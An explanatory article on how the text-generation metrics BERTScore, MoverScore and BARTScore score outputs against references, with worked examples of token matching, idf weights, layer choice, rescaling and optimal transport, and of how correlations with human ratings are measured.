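# How BERTScore, MoverScore and BARTScore score generated text without human ratings, and where each fails

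## What does it mean to score text with a pretrained model?

BERTScore, MoverScore and BARTScore are automatic metrics for machine-written text such as translations, summaries and image captions. Each takes two texts and returns a number that should be higher when a human would rate the writing higher. All three use a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of a language from a large amount of text.

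The three metrics use pretrained models in different ways. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches the words of two texts by comparing the vectors that a model computes for them. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) uses similar vectors to measure how far the content of one text would have to move to match the other. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) does no matching and instead measures the probability that a model assigns to one text given another.

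Scoring usually involves three texts. The source is the input, such as a German sentence or a news article. The candidate is a system's output for that source, and the reference is a good answer to the same source, usually written by a person. Some test sets have several references for each source, but many have only one. Asking people to judge the candidate is the most trusted method, but it is expensive. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that this expense keeps samples small, so comparisons between systems often lack statistical power. A metric costs almost nothing per text, so a developer can run it over a whole test set after every change.

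People also rate text on different qualities. Yuan and colleagues list seven, including fluency (freedom from grammatical and formatting errors), factuality (whether the source supports every statement) and adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original). A single score has to approximate human ratings of one of these qualities or a blend of them.

### Counting shared words

Before 2019, the standard metrics counted the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a candidate shares with the reference. BLEU, the most common metric in machine translation, starts from precision, the fraction of n-grams in the candidate that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so if the reference contains "cars" once, the candidate "cars cars cars cars" gets credit for one match. BLEU typically does this for runs of one to four words, pools the counts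 over the whole test set, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, and lowers the result for candidates that are too short. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, emphasizes recall, the fraction of n-grams in the reference that also occur in the candidate.

Both counts depend on exact wording. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates, only one of which means the same thing.

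| Candidate | Its words found in the reference | Its word pairs found in the reference | Reference words it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

The wrong candidate scores higher in every column. A BLEU-style geometric mean over single words and word pairs is √(0.4 × 0.25), or about 0.32, for the sentence about travel and zero for the correct paraphrase. Neither candidate shares three words in a row with the reference, so full BLEU would give both zero without smoothing. METEOR, an older metric that also accepts word stems and synonyms from a lexicon, ranks the two candidates in the same order.

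The second weakness Zhang and colleagues name is that n-gram matching can miss changes in order. If a candidate turns "A because B" into "B because A", and A and B are long phrases, nearly every short n-gram still matches, so BLEU falls only slightly even though cause and effect are swapped. More references would help with the first weakness, since one of them might say "imported". But as Zhao and colleagues note, large summarisation datasets such as CNN/Daily Mail supply only one reference, and a good summary can be worded in many ways.

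### Two kinds of model

BERT, the model behind BERTScore and MoverScore, is an encoder, which turns text into vectors. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a vocabulary of 30,000. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total.

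The network passes text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer produces a vector for every token, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. Since each layer mixes in information from the rest of the passage, "bank" gets one vector in "river bank" and another in "bank loan". Researchers call these vectors contextual embeddings, to distinguish them from older word embeddings such as word2vec, which have one fixed vector per word. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors, so the newer metrics may be able to match "foreign" with "imported". A word has no single "BERT vector", because its vector depends on both the context and the layer, so anyone who builds a metric has to choose a layer or combine several.

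BART is an encoder-decoder that Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained to restore damaged documents. For their large model, they shuffled the sentences and hid 30% of the tokens, replacing whole spans with a single mask symbol so that the network also had to work out how many tokens were missing. The encoder turns the damaged text into vectors, much as BERT does. The decoder produces the restored text from left to right, and at each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. With a paraphrase of our example as input and "people like foreign" already written, it might give "cars" a probability of 0.3 and "because" one of 0.0001 (invented figures). The probability of the whole text given the input is the product of the probabilities the decoder gives to the text's own tokens at each step.

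BERT doesn't provide such a figure as directly, because it predicts missing tokens independently of one another. Yuan and colleagues also think earlier metrics use BERT wastefully, because it learns to predict words during pretraining, but the metrics discard the layer that makes the predictions and keep only the vectors beneath it. They favor BARTScore partly because it uses a model for the task it was trained on. That is a reasonable design argument, but only a comparison with human ratings can show whether it produces a better metric.

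### Cosine similarity and idf weights

BERTScore compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, the products for (3, 4) and (4, 3) add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling a vector doesn't change the cosine, because only direction counts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. MoverScore instead measures the straight-line distance between vectors, so a smaller number means a closer match.

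A candidate sentence should lose more for getting "canoe" wrong than for getting "the" wrong. Inverse document frequency, or idf, is a simple way to give rarer words more weight. Zhang and colleagues define a token's idf weight as the negative logarithm of the fraction of reference sentences that contain it. If "the" occurs in 900 of 1,000 references, its weight is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If "canoe" occurs in 2 of them, its weight is −ln(0.002), about 6.2, nearly sixty times as much. Because the counts come only from the references, the weights are the same for every system tested on the same data.

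Rarity is only a rough guide to importance, however, because common words such as "not" can also be important. Weighting by rarity is optional in BERTScore but built into MoverScore's formulas. Yuan and colleagues tried it for BARTScore and found it did no better than weighting all tokens equally.

### What "zero-shot" does and does not mean

A trained metric such as COMET or BLEURT learns from examples: its makers collect texts with human quality ratings and adjust a model until it predicts the ratings. Zhang and colleagues object that this needs costly ratings for each dataset and may carry over badly to new subjects. BERTScore, MoverScore and BARTScore skip that step. They are zero-shot metrics in the sense that no human ratings of text quality go into training the model. (Yuan and colleagues prefer the word "unsupervised".)

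Some of the "pretrained" models behind these metrics have also been fine-tuned, or trained further, on task-specific data. For MoverScore, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other or whether the two are paraphrases. For two of the BARTScore variants, Yuan and colleagues started from a BART model fine-tuned on news summaries, and they trained one of these variants further on 30,000 paraphrase examples. None of this data includes ratings of writing quality.

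Human ratings still influence these metrics through the choice of settings. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, publishes translations together with people's judgements of them, and Zhang and colleagues used the 2016 set to pick the best layer of each model for BERTScore. Yuan and colleagues used the 2018 set to search for a phrase to add to the text in translation tests, and chose "Such as". A handful of choices like these cannot fit the ratings as closely as full training can, but a "zero-shot" result on translation still depends partly on earlier translation ratings. The settings also may not be the best ones for dialogue or medical notes.

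### How researchers test a metric

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings for a set of texts, compute the metric on the same texts, and measure the agreement with one of three common correlation coefficients. Suppose people rated five candidates from 1 to 5, and a metric scored them as follows (rank 1 is the lowest).

| Candidate | Human rating | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
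|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.65 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |

- Pearson's r measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line. Subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the paired results and add them up, which gives 0.95. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(10 × 0.125). The result is 0.85.
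- Spearman's ρ looks only at ranks. B and C are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.90.
- Kendall's τ counts pairs. Of the ten possible pairs, people and metric agree on the order of nine and disagree on one (B and C), so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. A common variant adjusts for ties.

If the metric had given E a score of 0.70 instead of 0.95, Pearson's r would rise to 0.90 and the other two coefficients would not change. So a correlation of 0.85 means little unless the reader knows which coefficient it is.

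The meaning of the correlation also depends on what the rows represent. If A to E are single translations of a sentence, it is a segment-level correlation, which measures how well the metric grades individual texts. If they are five translation systems, and each number is an average over a thousand sentences, it is a system-level correlation, which measures how well the metric ranks systems. A metric can do the second perfectly and still fail at the first. For example, people might rate three outputs from each of three systems, giving 1, 2, 3 to the first system, 2, 3, 4 to the second and 3, 4, 5 to the third, while the metric gives 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, then 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, then 0.82, 0.80, 0.78. The system averages have a correlation of 1, but the correlation within each system is −1.

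Real data show a milder form of this. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 32 metrics on 30 sets of human ratings. They report that BERTScore's correlation with these ratings averaged 0.60 across systems and −0.02 across the outputs of a single system. They also found that no two of the twelve common combinations of correlation coefficient and grouping ranked the metrics in the same order.

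"Segment-level" correlation has more than one definition. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses a common one, which computes the correlation across different systems' outputs for each input and then averages over inputs. Other researchers pool all the outputs, which can raise a metric's correlation just because some inputs are harder than others. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) give an example from the 2024 English–German data. Two dummy metrics that gave every candidate translation of a given segment the same score still ranked 13th and 15th of 26 under pooled Pearson correlation.

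Few test sets compare more than a dozen or two systems, so system-level rankings of metrics are unstable. A metric can also put systems in the right order but misjudge the size of the difference between them. Gao and colleagues (2026) used scores from GEMBA, a language model prompted to grade translations, to build 95% confidence intervals for the gap between two systems. The intervals were narrow, and only about 30% contained the gap that human raters had found. They propose keeping a small sample of human ratings and using the metric to supplement it.

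Even a high correlation at the right level doesn't show which errors the metric fails to penalise. Suppose a metric agrees exactly with human ratings on 990 of 1,000 translations, with those ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5. The other ten are each missing a "not", and people rate them 1 while the metric gives them 5. Pearson's r for the whole set would still be 0.96, even though the metric misses every dropped negation, because such errors are rare in the sample.

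Figures from different papers cannot be used to rank the metrics against each other. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes how each well-known metric was first validated, and the tasks, datasets, types of correlation coefficient and levels of evaluation all differ.

To find specific weaknesses, researchers therefore use stress tests, in which they damage good text in a known way and check whether the score drops. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) runs such tests on metrics built on pretrained models, and warns that some of them, such as copying the source, could also be used to cheat the metrics. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), language models rewrite texts at six levels of damage, from 0 to 5, so that researchers can check BLEU, BERTScore or COMET against the damage level instead of a human rating.

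## How does BERTScore match tokens?

BERTScore matches each token in the candidate to the most similar token in the reference, and each token in the reference to the most similar token in the candidate. Precision is the average similarity of the first set of matches, recall is the average similarity of the second, and the F1 score combines the two. The calculation does not use the source.

### Building the similarity matrix

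BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens with the chosen model's tokenizer. Unless the user turns on weighting, all tokens count equally, so an unfamiliar surname split into four tokens has four times the influence of "the". For English, Zhang and colleagues mainly use RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure. Its tokenizer turns extra spaces into extra tokens, so they recommend removing those spaces in the instructions for their software package.

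The model then processes the two texts separately, and the package keeps the vectors from one layer. Each token's vector therefore reflects the words around it but nothing in the other text. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including start and end markers, so the package cuts off each text after 510 tokens.

Next, the software scales each vector to length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so a single matrix multiplication gives the similarity of every candidate token to every reference token. In modern_bert_score, a newer reimplementation built around the ModernBERT encoder, the matching takes three lines of code, which multiply the matrices, find the largest value in each row and find the largest value in each column.

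Implementations differ in how they treat the start and end markers. The modern_bert_score code drops them before matching. De Langen (2024), in *speechbrain.utils.bertscore module*, points out that the original software lets an ordinary token match a marker if nothing else is closer. That module, part of a speech-processing toolkit, prevents such matches by default, and according to its documentation, its scores may differ from the original's.

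Let s(x, y) be the cosine similarity between a reference token x and a candidate token y. For a reference of k tokens and a candidate of m tokens, the three scores are:

- Recall: R = (1/k) × the sum, over all reference tokens x, of the largest s(x, y) for any candidate token y
- Precision: P = (1/m) × the sum, over all candidate tokens y, of the largest s(x, y) for any reference token x
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

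### A worked example

Suppose the candidate has the tokens a, b and c, the reference has the tokens A, B and C, and the model's vectors give these (invented) similarities.

| | A | B | C | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest in column | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |

Precision is the average of the row maxima, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.867. Recall is the average of the column maxima, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.800. F1 is 2 × 0.867 × 0.800/(0.867 + 0.800) = 0.832.

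In the precision calculation, a and b both match A, and nothing matches B. This happens because BERTScore matches greedily, pairing each token with its most similar token in the other text even if that token already has a match. One-to-one matching would at best pair a with A, b with B and c with C, for an average similarity of 0.8. Precision is higher because b can share A. The poor coverage of B lowers only recall, where B's best match has a similarity of 0.6. MoverScore limits this sharing by using optimal transport instead.

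Greedy matching also ignores position, so a word at the start of the candidate can match one at the end of the reference without a penalty. Word order affects the score only by changing the words' contextual vectors.

Because the scores are averages, one bad word in a long sentence has little effect. If 19 tokens of a 20-token translation match perfectly and the last has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest partner, precision is still 0.99. This is probably one reason why *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) found the metric less sensitive to small errors, especially when the candidate closely resembles the reference.

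Zhang and colleagues score the candidate against each reference when there are several, and keep the highest score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, still describes taking the highest score as standard practice. A candidate that closely resembles one reference therefore loses nothing for differing from the others. A system's score is the average of its texts' scores, so a five-word sentence counts as much as a fifty-word one.

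BERTScore takes more computing than counting n-grams, but not much more. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used it to score an English–German test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. A common implementation of BLEU took 5.4 seconds.

### Precision, recall or F1?

Precision falls when the candidate contains words unlike any in the reference, so it is mainly a check for additions. Developers looking mainly for omissions can use recall, which falls when the reference contains words unlike any in the candidate.

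The choice made a large difference for image captions. Zhang and colleagues used human judgements of the twelve systems that entered a 2015 captioning challenge on COCO, a collection of photographs with about five human-written captions each. M1 is the percentage of a system's captions that people rated as good as or better than a human caption, and M2 is the percentage that people could not tell apart from human captions. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each version of BERTScore with M1 and M2.

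| Version of BERTScore | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.105 | −0.041 |
| Recall | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| F1 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| Recall with idf weights | 0.917 | 0.889 |

BERTScore's recall was a very good metric for these captions and its precision was useless, even though both were computed with the same model and from the same matrices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people prefer captions that mention the main objects in the picture, which is a matter of recall. BLEU, which is also based on precision, had a correlation of −0.019 on M1, no better than BERTScore's precision.

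Precision can rank a vague caption above an informative one, while recall ranks them the other way round. In this example, the reference is "man walks two dogs", identical words are assumed to have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs 0.4. The vague caption "man walks" has a precision of 1, because both of its words are in the reference, but a recall of only (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7. The informative caption "man walks two dogs outside" has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.

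If precision ranks the systems badly, F1 can too, even when recall ranks them well. This is because F1 is almost the same as the plain average of precision and recall when the two are close together (in the three-token example, 0.832 against 0.833).

With only twelve systems, these correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.76 for F1's 0.322, and from about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall's 0.888. But *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) repeated the experiment with the smaller BERT model and again found a strong correlation for recall, 0.851 on M1, slightly higher than the original paper's 0.834.

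On some translation data the pattern is reversed, and precision correlates better with human ratings than recall does. When Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the WMT 2018 data, the correlations across the five Turkish-to-English systems were 0.791 for precision, 0.499 for F1 and 0.054 for recall. Five systems are too few to be conclusive, so the researchers also built 10,000 artificial "hybrid" systems, which took each sentence's translation from a randomly chosen real system. On these, the gap was smaller but the order was the same, with precision at 0.846, F1 at 0.760 and recall at 0.540.

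For other language pairs the differences were usually small, and neither precision nor recall was consistently higher. For individual German-to-English translations, for example, Kendall's τ was 0.541 for precision, 0.546 for recall and 0.550 for F1. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation because it was the most reliable of the three across settings.

Precision and recall can also track different qualities. In another test, people rated shortened texts on how well they kept the original's meaning and how grammatical they were. Recall correlated at 0.64 with the meaning ratings but only 0.29 with the grammar ratings. Precision correlated at 0.36 and 0.47, and F1 at 0.58 and 0.41. This may be because lost content leaves reference tokens without a good match, while clumsy phrasing adds candidate tokens that match nothing in the reference well. F1 may be the wrong score for a developer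 who cares mostly about one of these qualities.

### Weighting rare tokens

With idf weights, BERTScore replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. If w(x) is the weight of token x, recall becomes:

R = [sum over x of w(x) × the largest s(x, y)] / [sum over x of w(x)]

Precision uses the weights of the candidate's tokens in the same way. In the three-token example, suppose a and A are common words with a weight of 0.1, b and B have a weight of 3, and c and C have a weight of 2. Recall is then (0.1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9)/5.1 = 0.724, down from 0.800, because the poorly matched B makes up more than half the weight. Precision falls to 0.841 and F1 to 0.778.

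The weights come from the references alone, so a candidate may contain tokens that have no count. The software adds one to the counts to handle this. In modern_bert_score, a token that occurs in n of M references has the weight ln((M + 1)/(n + 1)). With 1,000 references, a token found in none of them has the largest possible weight, ln(1,001), or about 6.9. A candidate token that appears in no reference therefore strongly affects precision.

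Zhang and colleagues warn that the token weights become unreliable when the test set has few references. With only one reference, the formula gives each of its tokens a weight of ln(2/2) = 0, so recall becomes zero divided by zero.

On real data, the weights clearly helped with captions, raising the M1 correlation for recall from 0.888 to 0.917. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people pay more attention to content words. The weights made almost no difference on single translations. Kendall's τ for F1 rose from 0.404 to 0.408 for Czech into English and fell from 0.264 to 0.260 for Chinese into English.

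For Turkish-to-English translation, idf weights had opposite effects in two comparisons. They raised the correlation of F1 from 0.499 to 0.826 across the five real systems, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.453 across the 10,000 hybrids built from the same translations. Either comparison alone would have been misleading. Zhang and colleagues left the weights out of most of their later experiments.

Chen and colleagues studied idf weighting in BERTScore and MoverScore across seven languages. It generally helped in English but was much less dependable in other languages, and BERTScore was less sensitive to it than MoverScore. BERTScore did almost as well on English translations when they replaced the usual weights with ones from randomly chosen English sentences. The choice of texts used to compute the weights thus seems to matter little for BERTScore, as long as the set is large enough.

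### Choosing a layer and a model

Each layer of the model produces different vectors, and so a different BERTScore. To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues computed F1 from each one and compared it with human ratings of translations from WMT's 2016 data, which has 560 rated translations into English from each of six languages. For Chinese they used 2017 data. They kept the layer whose scores agreed best with the ratings. For RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, this was layer 17 of 24. It was layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT and layer 7 of 24 for XLNet-large, which has a different training task.

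In all the models tested, BERTScore's agreement with human judgments dropped markedly in the final layers. Earlier research had also found that middle layers work better for tasks that depend on meaning. The last layers probably specialise in the task the model was trained on, such as guessing a hidden token, which may make their vectors less suitable for comparing words.

Choosing the layer brings a little human judgement into BERTScore, but the main tests measured the reported correlations on translations from a different year than those used to choose the layer.

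The best layer for translation may not suit other texts. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of a range of models on French speech recognition. They measured how often BERTScore gave the higher score to the automatic transcript that people had preferred from a pair. A middle layer often did best, but for several models the last layer did, and they found no way to predict this in advance. They recommend tuning the choice of layer for each model.

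The choice of model also matters. On single translations from German into English in the 2017 data, Zhang and colleagues got a Pearson correlation of 0.671 for F1 with the smaller BERT and 0.745 with RoBERTa-large. XLNet-large reached only 0.627, although it has twice as many layers as the smaller BERT. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues also found that larger models were not always better. Their two best models were a French encoder fine-tuned to represent whole sentences and the many times larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Both had been further trained to produce good embeddings, which seems to have mattered more than size.

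Zhang and colleagues have since extended their package to support about 130 models. They now recommend a DeBERTa model, a later relative of BERT, because its scores agree better with the 2016 translation ratings. But RoBERTa-large is still the default, and many users never change it. *Beyond Imitation*, from October 2026, used RoBERTa-large.

### Rescaling the scores

In theory a BERTScore can be anywhere between −1 and 1. In practice, scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, so a bad text can get a score that looks excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional rescaling:

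rescaled score = (score − b)/(1 − b)

Here b is a baseline, the average BERTScore of random pairs of unrelated sentences. A pair with a score equal to the baseline gets 0, a perfect match still gets 1, and a pair below the baseline gets a negative number. The paper describes a million random pairs of sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by Zhang, Kishore and Wu that accompanies the software, instead describes a million sentences in half a million pairs. Either number is large enough for a stable average.

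In the package's example, which uses RoBERTa-large, rescaling lowers the F1 of the sample texts from 0.9593 to 0.7590. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, the typical score for two unrelated English sentences before rescaling. On the 2018 translations from German into English, rescaling lowered the average from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

Precision, recall and F1 each need a separate baseline for every combination of language, model and layer. The software rescales F1 directly instead of recalculating it from the rescaled precision and recall. The difference is slight in the package's example, where recalculating would give 0.7586 instead of 0.7590.

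Rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not change any ranking. Because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides the result by the same positive number, Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ also stay the same. Rescaling makes differences look larger. With a baseline of 0.83, a gap of 0.01 between two systems becomes about 0.06, though it is no more likely to reflect a real difference in quality.

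## How does MoverScore work, and does it improve on BERTScore's matching?

MoverScore represents each text as weighted points in space, one per word or short phrase, and finds the least total movement needed to shift the candidate's weights onto the reference's. BERTScore's greedy matching can leave some tokens unmatched, but MoverScore has to account for every token in both texts. Tests on translations suggest that this stricter matching adds little or nothing. MoverScore's early lead over BERTScore seems to have come from better word vectors, which BERTScore can also use.

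### Word Mover's Distance

*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) introduced Word Mover's Distance, the calculation underlying MoverScore. It is a version of the earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another and which researchers had used to compare images. Kusner and colleagues wanted to sort documents by topic, not to grade writing. They gave each document the label of its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection, and their distance beat all seven alternatives on six of eight collections.

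*From Word Embeddings to Document Distances* compares "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago", which share no content words. After dropping function words such as "the", each sentence has four words, each with a weight of 0.25. The plan with the smallest total distance moves "Obama" to "President", "speaks" to "greets", "media" to "press" and "Illinois" to "Chicago", for a total of 1.07. "The band gave a concert in Japan" also shares no content words with the sentence about the President, but its distance from that sentence is 1.63.

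The calculation is a linear programme, which means that it minimises a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. It has three ingredients:

- The cost matrix C, where C(i, j) is the distance between unit i of the candidate and unit j of the reference.
- The flow matrix F, where F(i, j) is the amount of weight that moves from i to j. No entry can be negative.
- The weights of the units, which add up to 1 in each text.

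The solver finds the flow F that minimizes the sum of all F(i, j) × C(i, j) under two constraints. Each row of F must sum to the weight of its candidate unit, and each column to the weight of its reference unit, so all the candidate's weight leaves and every part of the reference receives exactly its share.

The three-token example from BERTScore shows the effect of the constraints. MoverScore uses straight-line distances, so the similarities need converting first. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with cosine similarity s, the squared distance is u·u + v·v − 2u·v = 1 + 1 − 2s, so the distance is √(2 − 2s). A similarity of 0.9 becomes a distance of √0.2, or 0.447. The full cost matrix is:

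| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.447 | 1.000 | 1.183 |
| b | 0.632 | 0.894 | 1.265 |
| c | 1.183 | 1.265 | 0.447 |

With a weight of 1/3 on every token, the plan with the smallest average distance moves a to A, b to B and c to C. That distance is (0.447 + 0.894 + 0.447)/3 = 0.596. Token b is closer to A than to B, but a already supplies the 1/3 that A can receive, and B must receive 1/3 too. Moving a to B and b to A instead would raise the average distance to 0.693. The average similarity under the original plan is 0.800, compared with 0.867 for BERTScore's precision.

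A unit's weight can also split among several units in the other text. This happens whenever the texts differ in length, because a word with a weight of 1/3 cannot send all of it to a word that can receive only 1/4. When Kusner and colleagues shortened their first sentence to "Obama speaks in Illinois", the leftover weight went to less similar words, and the distance from the sentence about the President rose from 1.07 to 1.30.

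### What MoverScore adds

Kusner and colleagues used word2vec. Zhao and colleagues replaced its fixed vectors with contextual embeddings from the smaller, 12-layer BERT and changed the calculation in several other ways.

MoverScore can move n-grams as well as single words. An n-gram's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, each multiplied by the word's idf weight. The n-gram's weight is the sum of those idf weights, divided by a constant so that the weights in a text add up to 1. Suppose the words of "people like foreign cars" have the (invented) idf weights 2, 1, 4 and 3. The three bigrams, or two-word runs, then have raw weights of 3, 5 and 7, which become 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47 after division by their sum, 15.

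As a side effect, using bigrams counts words in the middle of a text twice and words at the ends only once. In the example, "foreign" contributes 8 of the 15 units, or 53%, up from 40% with single words, while "cars" falls from 30% to 20%. Bigrams also make the score slightly sensitive to word order, because it now matters which words are neighbours. But a bigram's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, so the order of the two words inside it matters only through their contextual vectors.

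The n-gram can also be the whole sentence. Each text then has a single vector, so there is no matching to optimise. Zhao and colleagues tested this version on translations, where it did clearly worse than moving words, with an average correlation of 0.667 instead of 0.743. They suspect that reducing a sentence to one vector loses important information.

BERTScore takes its vectors from one layer. MoverScore combines BERT's last five layers with power means, a family of averages. For the values z₁ to z₅ that one vector entry takes in the five layers, the power mean with exponent p is:

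[(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + z₃ᵖ + z₄ᵖ + z₅ᵖ)/5]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p goes to +∞ it becomes the largest value, and as p goes to −∞ the smallest. MoverScore uses all three. If an entry has the values −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.3 in the five layers, the results are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The software joins the three vectors end to end, so each word gets 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers. Zhang and colleagues studied the released code and report that it scales the vectors to length 1 both before and after joining them. The formula √(2 − 2s) therefore applies to the combined vectors of single words.

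Power means performed about as well as the best single layer. On the 2017 translation data, Zhao and colleagues' correlations over seven language pairs average 0.725 for power means and between 0.714 (layer 8) and 0.726 (layer 10) for single layers. Power means also remove the need to pick a layer, which helps because the best one varied between language pairs.

The last major change is fine-tuning BERT on labelled sentence pairs. Of the three datasets Zhao and colleagues tried, MNLI helped most. Its labels show whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This training may help because two sentences with nearly the same words can contradict each other, so the model has to detect differences in meaning. Fine-tuning on MNLI raised the correlation with overall ratings of image captions from 0.780 to 0.813, but on BAGEL, a set of dialogue-system responses, it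 lowered the correlation with informativeness ratings from 0.298 to 0.285.

MoverScore also makes some smaller changes. Its code drops punctuation and, when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, keeps only the first piece's vector. An unfamiliar surname split into four pieces therefore counts once instead of four times. For summaries, Zhao and colleagues also removed function words. Chen and colleagues note that this preprocessing makes two users more likely to get scores they can't compare.

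MoverScore also computes idf weights separately for the candidates and the references, whereas BERTScore takes all its weights from the references. As a result, MoverScore can assign a distance above zero to a candidate that is identical to its reference. For example, if a two-word candidate has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the same words in the reference have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a tenth of the weight has to move between two different words. The distance can also change when other candidates in the test set change, because they help to determine the weights.

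The paper defines MoverScore as a distance d, so lower is better, and reports absolute correlations, which ignore the sign. Two simple ways to convert the distance to a score where higher is better are 1 − d and 1/(1 + d), which turn the distance of 0.596 into 0.404 and 0.626. Both rank individual texts in the same order. Using 1 − d changes only the sign of Pearson's r, but 1/(1 + d) is nonlinear, so it can change the size of r and even the order of two systems with similar averages.

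### Greedy matching is transport with one constraint

Removing one of the transport constraints turns MoverScore's matching into BERTScore's. Suppose all of the candidate's weight must still be moved, but each reference token can receive any amount. Moving each candidate token's full weight to its nearest reference token then minimizes the total weighted distance. In the example, a and b both go to A and c goes to C, which is the matching behind BERTScore's precision. Removing the candidate's constraint instead gives the matching behind recall.

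Kusner and colleagues had already described this in 2015 as a fast approximation to their distance. Chen, Lan and colleagues later proved the result for BERTScore's form of precision and recall in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*.

With the same vectors and weights, the average similarity along a transport plan cannot exceed either precision or recall. Precision matches each candidate token entirely to its most similar reference token, and no transport plan can give that token a higher average similarity. The same holds for reference tokens and recall. In the three-token example, the transport similarity of 0.800 equals recall because the matches used for recall are already one-to-one.

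The captions from the discussion of precision and recall illustrate the effect on scores. The reference is still "man walks two dogs", and the similarity is still 1 for identical words and 0.4 for all other pairs.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 | Transport similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man walks | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| man walks two dogs outside | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

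For "man walks", half the weight has to move to "two" and "dogs". For the longer caption, the weight of "outside" can only move to poor matches. In both cases transport gives the lower of precision and recall, while F1 lies between them. Transport therefore penalises both omissions and additions, but a single distance doesn't show which occurred. MoverScore also doesn't offer a choice between precision and recall, as BERTScore does.

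Using distances instead of similarities can also change which matching plan is chosen. Suppose each text has two tokens, and one plan pairs them at similarities of 1.0 and 0.5 while another pairs them at 0.8 and 0.8. The second plan has the higher average similarity, 0.80 against 0.75, but the first has the lower average distance, (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 against 0.632, so MoverScore would choose the first. Greedy matching picks the same tokens under either measure, because the nearest token is also the most similar.

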